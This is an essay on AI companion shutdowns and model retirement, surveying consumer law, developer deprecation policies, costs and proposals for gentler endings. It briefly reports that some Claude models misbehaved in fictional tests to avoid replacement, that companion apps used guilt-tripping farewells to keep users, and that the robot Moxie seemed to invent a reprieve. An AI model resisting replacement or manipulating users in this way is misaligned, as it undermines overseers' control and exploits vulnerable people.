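Federal consumer law bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC decision against the pest-control company Orkin, which had raised the annual fees on more than 200,000 contracts after promising customers that the fees would never go up. People who paid for lifetime access to an AI companion could make a similar argument if the company broke its promise.

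The closest precedent for a closure is from 2016, when Nest turned off the servers needed by Revolv, its $300 device for controlling lights and other home equipment. FTC staff were concerned that this would cause unjustified harm that owners could not avoid, but they closed their investigation, partly because Nest had sold few of the devices and was offering full refunds. An AI companion company that gave 30 days' notice and kept everyone's annual payments would therefore be taking a legal risk. But the case did not establish a minimum notice period or a right to a refund.

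In November 2024, FTC staff checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found that 163 (89%) did not say how long the device would receive software updates. The staff warned that leaving this out could break federal rules on warranty information for products that cost more than $15, and that misleading buyers about how long a product would remain usable could also count as a deceptive practice. This guidance is a non-binding staff opinion, and it is more relevant to robots and wearable assistants than to a companion app.

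### Proposals to keep services going

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that is about to cease operations and can no longer comply with the act to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The act does not say how early the warning must come. It covers many connected devices and much downloadable software, so it would probably cover a companion app on a phone. In most cases it also requires security updates for at least five years, but these would not keep a companion service running.

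The main campaign for stronger duties concerns video games. Many games stop working when their publisher turns off its servers, even if customers paid for them in full. The petition "Stop Destroying Videogames" asked the EU to require publishers to leave such games playable. It collected more than 1.29 million valid signatures, according to the European Commission (2026). Its organisers said they wanted the rule to apply only to future games.

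On 16 June 2026 the Commission declined to propose such a law, calling it disproportionate because of publishers' intellectual property, the cost of redesigning games and the security risks of unmaintained games. Instead, it promised to discuss a voluntary code of conduct with the industry and consumer groups. Michael McGrath, the consumer protection commissioner, said in the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) that players should be "appropriately reimbursed" if a game ended earlier than they could reasonably expect. The law firm William Fry advised businesses that the lack of a mandate does not mean they have no obligations.

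This decision matters for AI companions because the Commission based it on rules that cover all digital services, and its review of Directive 2019/770 will cover them too. If the Commission concludes in that review that refunds are not enough when a service ends, the review could become the basis for a wider duty.

The campaigners have also turned to the Digital Fairness Act, which was already in preparation (Geigner, 2026, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*). The Commission proposed the Act on 11 November 2026. It covers subscriptions and AI agents that act on people's behalf, among other things (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes a ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6%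 of their worldwide turnover for widespread cross-border violations.

That ban might stop a closing app from hiding its refund form or having the companion beg the user to subscribe to another service. But the European Parliament and member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the new rules would not apply until 12 months after it became law.

California's Protect Our Games Act (AB 1921) would have created a much clearer duty. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a company would have had to give 60 days' notice before ending a service that a game needs, and then either help people keep using the game or give them a refund. The Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1921*. It then failed in a Senate committee on 29 June, where four members voted for it, three voted against it and the other four did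 not vote.

In October 2026, New York congressman Ritchie Torres announced a federal bill that would require the FTC to write rules on keeping purchased games playable, according to Campbell's *NY congressman to introduce bill protecting video game ownership* (2026). TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026) calls it the Power to the Players Act.

These American proposals cover games, not companion apps. A similar law for companion apps would double the notice in the example to 60 days, but letting the company choose between continued use and a refund would work less well. Some single-player games contact a server only to check that the customer has paid, so the publisher can remove the check and leave the game working. A companion needs a language model for every reply, and the app's company may only rent that model, so most companies would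 probably choose the refund. European consumer groups told the Commission that players mainly want to keep their games rather than get refunds, and many companion users would probably feel the same.

### Objections to a continuity duty

A legal duty to keep live replies running would be a serious expense for a company that is already failing, but a duty to keep records available would be much less of one. Suppose that 50,000 users each have 700,000 words of chat, as much as one Chinese woman exchanged with her AI boyfriend in two years. In English, that is about 4 megabytes per user, or 200 gigabytes in all. At a typical cloud price of two or three cents per gigabyte, storing it would cost about $5 a month. If replies cost 50 cents per user per month, running the companions would cost $25,000 a month. The company would also have to pay someone to secure the archive and handle requests, but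 providing access to old chats would still cost far less than generating new ones.

Fixed duties could also discourage small companies from launching new products. That is a stronger reason to make the requirements depend on a service's size, or on how much users have paid in advance, than to let a company delete years of conversations without warning.

Another objection is that a duty is hard to enforce once a company has no money or staff. Customers who are owed refunds then have to compete with other creditors, and a regulator may have no company left to fine. Lawmakers can partly solve this by making companies prepare while they are still solvent. EU law already requires package holiday companies to arrange protection for customers' payments in case the company goes bankrupt. A similar rule for annual and lifetime subscriptions would raise prices, and some start-ups might stop selling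 long subscriptions, which would leave their users with less to lose if the service closed.

A duty to keep a product running could also force a company to keep offering a dangerous chatbot. In California, a company that had lost the staff who maintained its crisis protocol might have to break either existing law or the new one. Lawmakers could add a safety exception, but companies would then have a reason to describe commercial closures as safety decisions. A regulator could ask for evidence, although checking it takes time. A duty that covered only access to old conversations would avoid most of this conflict.

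## What have firms promised, and what would a better ending look like?

Since the law sets few minimum standards for closing an AI service or replacing its model, users depend mostly on what companies choose to promise. The large model developers publish retirement policies, but write them mainly for businesses that use their models through an API. Researchers have proposed endings designed for people attached to an AI companion, but hardly anyone has tested them.

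### What the large developers promise

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. All 11 of its retirement announcements since September 2024 meet that minimum, but the notice has become shorter. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months, while the five announcements in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its API. The listed dates cover the API and certain cloud platforms, not the Claude app.

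Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adds a promise to keep the weights (the trained parameters) of every publicly released model, and of future models used heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made this promise partly because some users value a particular model's character and researchers still want to study old models. It also cites safety, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models misbehaved when they had no other way to avoid replacement. The company considers it possible, though speculative, that retirement affects a model's welfare.

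Anthropic also interviews models about their development and use when it retires them, and records any preferences they express, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were broadly neutral about retirement but included a request for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. In it, Anthropic advises users to try their usual conversations on newer models before the old one is retired, turn on memory, and ask Claude to write instructions for itself based on chats they liked. It admits that these methods "can only go so far".

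Claude Opus 3 has been treated most generously. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also started a newsletter of essays by the model, because its retirement interview included a request for somewhere to publish reflections. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models. It has retired seven more since then, and still says it hopes to offer public access to past models "at some point".

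OpenAI promises developers longer notice. Its *Deprecations* sets minimums of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January, only three months later. Neither model's name identifies it as a preview or specialised version, and OpenAI lists no safety reason for the shorter period. One developer complained on OpenAI's community forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

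OpenAI has promised to be clear with ordinary ChatGPT users about "what's changing and when", but it has not set a minimum notice period for them. GPT-5's users got three months' notice of its removal, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), while GPT-4o's users got 15 days. Developers who used chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, got 91 days.

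Businesses that train an OpenAI model further, for example on a character's past replies, lose their version when the original model shuts down. From 6 January 2027, existing customers also cannot start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, so they will not be able to repeat the training there on a newer model.

Google often keeps developers' requests working by sending them to a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notes, records that on 2 November 2026 Google announced the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. From 1 December, 29 days later, requests for them went to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite and were charged at those models' prices. Google gave two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*, business customers have a notice period in their terms of service.

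Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that such a switch is worse than a shutdown, because an error would alert the developer on the first day. Requests with certain old settings fail, but the rest get replies from a different model. If a companion app used Gemini 2.5 Pro, its characters could have changed overnight without the app's company changing anything. A shutdown would also have upset users, but the company would have known why they were complaining.

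Companion apps have no comparable standard, and their notice has ranged from about a week for Soulmate to nine weeks for the therapy chatbot Woebot. The table compares the companies' rules, or their recent practice where they have none.

| | Notice | Access after retirement | Export | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Opus 3 for paying users; no promise for other models | Conversations stay in the user's account | Weights kept for the company's lifetime |
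| OpenAI, for developers | At least six months, three months or about two weeks, depending on the model | Sometimes, by arranging dedicated capacity | Developers keep their own records | None in the retirement policy |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT users | No minimum; 15 to 90 days in recent cases | Limited, for some business and education customers | Conversations stay in the user's account | None in the retirement policy |
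| Google, for developers | Two to four weeks in recent cases | Requests go to another model | Developers keep their own records | None in the release notes |
| Companion apps | No common minimum | Depends on the app; Character.AI keeps PipSqueak 2 as a "Legacy" option | Depends on the app; Doubao had no bulk export | No common practice |

### Why stored weights do not give users access

When Anthropic retires a model, it normally ends public access but keeps the weights, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* compares this to keeping discontinued products boxed up in a warehouse. To produce replies, a provider has to load the weights into the memory of specialised chips, keep compatible software running, and reserve those chips even when nobody is talking to the model.

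Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte.

- Storage: 1,000 gigabytes × 2.5 cents = $25 a month
- One running copy: 16 chips × $2.50 an hour × 730 hours = $29,200 a month

The number of chips and the prices are assumptions, but they show why a company can easily promise to store a model and still refuse to run it. Running this copy would cost about $3 a month each if 10,000 subscribers shared it, but $292 each if only 100 did. Subscriptions could therefore keep a popular old model available, but probably not one with a few devoted users.

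Anthropic gives a similar explanation, saying that its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the company for going further than other AI developers but added that it still needed practical ways to give people access. Under a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI manages to offer around a hundred models. Another suggested restarting old models from time to time, which might suit researchers but would not help someone who talks to a companion every evening.

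Running the old weights would not restore a companion unless its persona, memories and hidden instructions were also kept. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company does, and outsiders cannot check that the weights are still intact.

### Assessing a change before making it

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies assess how users are likely to be affected before they update a model or add a safety measure. This would include considering whom users are likely to hold responsible and whether they will understand that an ending is final. The researchers also want experts in grief and mental health to work within product teams, instead of being called in only after something has gone wrong.

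Do and colleagues provide a more specific method, in which a provider rates a planned change on their four risk factors. The evidence behind the ratings is still imprecise. Most changes would also be rated risky, since most past disruptions were high on at least one factor. The ratings are probably more useful for planning a change than for deciding whether to make it. For example, a company that closes its service can't avoid ending relationships, but it can often offer an export tool and explain the closure in advance.

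Companies might give themselves low ratings, especially when a high one would delay a launch. Publishing the assessment would let users and researchers compare it with what happened. A full assessment could also delay an urgent safety fix. In that case, the company could make the fix first and spend the next few days assessing what support users need.

### Setting a minimum notice period

California's failed bill on video games would have required 60 days' notice, the same as Anthropic's minimum for its models. A rule like this would have given Soulmate's users 60 days to save their conversations instead of one week. The small experiment on warnings does not show how long the notice period should be, and nobody has compared 30, 60 and 90 days for companion users.

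Anthropic's record suggests that companies may treat a minimum period as the normal one. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models to businesses, instead sets a retirement date when a generally available model launches. The date is 18 months after launch, and after 12 months only existing customers can use the model. A companion app could similarly guarantee each model until a stated date. Before becoming attached to a model, people would then know how long they could count on it, although they might forget the date after a year of daily conversations.

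Any minimum notice period needs exceptions. Microsoft can shorten its period if a model has security or compliance problems. A government can also force a withdrawal, as with the US export control order reported in iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. For small companion apps, the more common problem is that the company may run out of money before the notice period ends, so a minimum works only if somebody has paid for those last weeks.

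### Designing a relationship that can end

Poonsiriwong and colleagues developed four design principles from the reactions they found on Reddit and from research on grief and motivation. They illustrated each with a series of example app screens that show the companion as a cloud, because people expect clouds to form and disappear.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | What the example app does |
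|---|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Users can't tell whether a companion is really gone | Invites the user to end the relationship, marks the end with a shared ritual and makes clear that the companion was not real |
| Restoration, not rumination | Users keep trying to repair the companion | Closes one "story", reviews the social skills the user has practised and suggests what to work on next |
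| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Users grieve intensely for humanlike characters | Labels role-play clearly, keeps an exit button on the screen and asks afterwards what the user learned |
| Relatedness, not dependency | Users may replace one AI companion with another | Lists things the user has done well with other people and helps them write to a friend |

The second principle draws on the Dual Process Model of grief, by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut. In this model, people adapt to a loss by moving back and forth between facing it and attending to the rest of their lives. Someone who reloads old conversations every night is stuck on facing the loss. The example app therefore acknowledges the ending but soon turns to friends, family and new activities.

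These are drawings, and nobody has yet tested whether they reduce distress. The principles fit some products much better than others. An app that helps shy people practise conversation can reasonably treat the end of the relationship as a success, but someone who pays for a lifelong partner may feel rejected when the app congratulates them and suggests moving on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some users have no accepting community to return to, and that others may prefer an AI relationship. A subscription business also loses money each time a user successfully leaves.

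One of the screens has the companion propose the ending. This might prevent the cycle of repairs, since users seldom tried to reverse a companion's apparent decision to leave. But users would lose the advantage of choosing the ending themselves, and an ending the company programs into a companion is still the company's decision. If the company has actually run out of money, the app would also be misleading users about why the relationship is over.

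Building in an end from the start is easier to defend when the user chooses the end. An app could let people set a date or a goal, remind them when they reach it, and make it easy to extend or leave.

### Farewell conversations

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest a "sunset mode", in which a companion talks about a change before it happens. The provider would add the facts to the persona's instructions, including the last day, the reason and how to save conversations. Users could ask questions and say goodbye, and the companion would reply in its familiar voice. Some people want this, since many participants in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues chose to say goodbye, although a few felt worse afterwards.

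Companies also have a reason to use goodbyes to keep customers. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or anger.

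A closing app could use the same tactics to move users to another of its owner's products. To prevent this, the provider could keep the last conversation free of offers and appeals to stay, and use fixed text for the essential facts. Fixed text would also stop the model from inventing a reprieve, as the robot Moxie seemed to do. Users should be able to skip the farewell, since some will find it painful or absurd.

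### Temporary access to the old model

When a company replaces a model, it can run the old and new versions side by side and let users move when they are ready. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend this, and OpenAI already offers some businesses a limited period with older models. In the experiments on imagined updates, people expected to mourn less when they could go back. An overlap would also let users find out which of a companion's habits they could restore with new instructions.

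Access to the old model may prolong some people's dependence, though, because an overlap without an end date could keep them hoping. A fixed date shown in the app would make the ending clearer. The provider also has to maintain the old model's filters and crisis responses until that date. It should not offer continued access to a model it considers dangerous.

OpenAI offers access through dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but only "in some cases", and a developer has to negotiate it with the sales team. A large companion company might be able to afford it, but an individual who misses GPT-4o almost certainly could not.

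### Portable personas

Poonsiriwong and colleagues want platforms to let users export records of their relationships in open, readable formats. To make a companion portable, the export would need to include its persona, memories, conversations and settings, each labelled so that another app could import it. The Data Transfer Initiative called for a common format. Without one, users have to paste text into a new service and guess which parts matter.

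The Reddit data support this kind of practical help, but they do not distinguish between exports, refunds and access to an old model. An export is valuable to someone who only wants to reread the conversations, even if the companion does not survive the move.

A single file containing years of private conversations is also a serious privacy risk. An abusive partner with a few minutes on someone's phone could download it, and a fake "companion rescue" service could persuade users to upload it. The file may also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to this. A company could let users export the persona without the conversations. It could also ask for the password again, email the user about each export and delay the download for a day. These checks would slow down honest users, which would matter little if they had 60 days' notice but would be a serious problem if they had only six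 days.

### Escrow and open release

Business customers have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a software supplier fails. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent and updates the deposited copy after major releases. If the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the product, the agent releases the code to the customer, who can then keep the software running. US bankruptcy law gives some protection to customers who license software, but people who use a companion app normally have no right to its code.

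A similar scheme for companions would need a deposit of the app's code, the hidden instructions, the filters, the model's weights and a guide to running them together. An agent could hold these for a successor company or a non-profit, while users' conversations stayed in a separate encrypted store. Many companion companies rent their model, however, and could deposit only what they own. Even a complete deposit would not pay for chips or staff, so escrow is most useful when somebody is ready to take over the service. The agent should also test the deposit while the company is still operating, since instructions that omit one password or outside service may be useless later.

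With open release, the company publishes the weights or server code for anyone to use. OpenMoxie shows that replacement server software can keep a device working after its maker fails. Some developers have asked OpenAI to go further and publish a model's weights. One thread on its forum, titled "Release Sora 2 open weights before shutdown", was about a video model that OpenAI then removed from its API on 24 September 2026. OpenAI has published the weights of other models, including gpt-oss-120b, which it designed for people to run themselves.

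A company cannot take back a model's weights once people have copied them. Anyone with enough skill can train away its refusals or run it without crisis responses and age checks, and the weights might reveal private conversations used in training. A large model would also be too expensive for most people to run at home. Publishing only the server code avoids much of the danger, because a family or volunteer group can connect it to a model from a company that still maintains its safeguards. A child's robot could then keep talking, though it may sound different.

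### Money for winding down

Most of these measures cost money just when a failing company has the least. If a regulator required companies to set some aside in advance, as with package holidays, an independent trustee could hold the money so that other creditors could not take it. The trustee would release it only for refunds, records, safety staff and a final period of service.

Suppose a companion app has 50,000 users and its replies cost 50 cents per user each month. A modest ending might cost:

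- two months of replies: 50,000 × $0.50 × 2 = $50,000
- three support and safety staff for two months: 3 × $10,000 × 2 = $60,000
- a secure archive for a year, including someone to handle requests: $20,000

The total is $130,000, or $2.60 per user, before any refunds. If 5,000 of the users pay $10 a month and the company saves 5% of that income, it will set aside $2,500 a month and reach the total in 52 months. Many start-ups fail sooner than that. A regulator could instead require insurance or a deposit from investors before a company sells an app's first subscription. This would protect users from the beginning, but it would make it harder for small companies to compete with Google, OpenAI and other firms that can easily afford the deposit.
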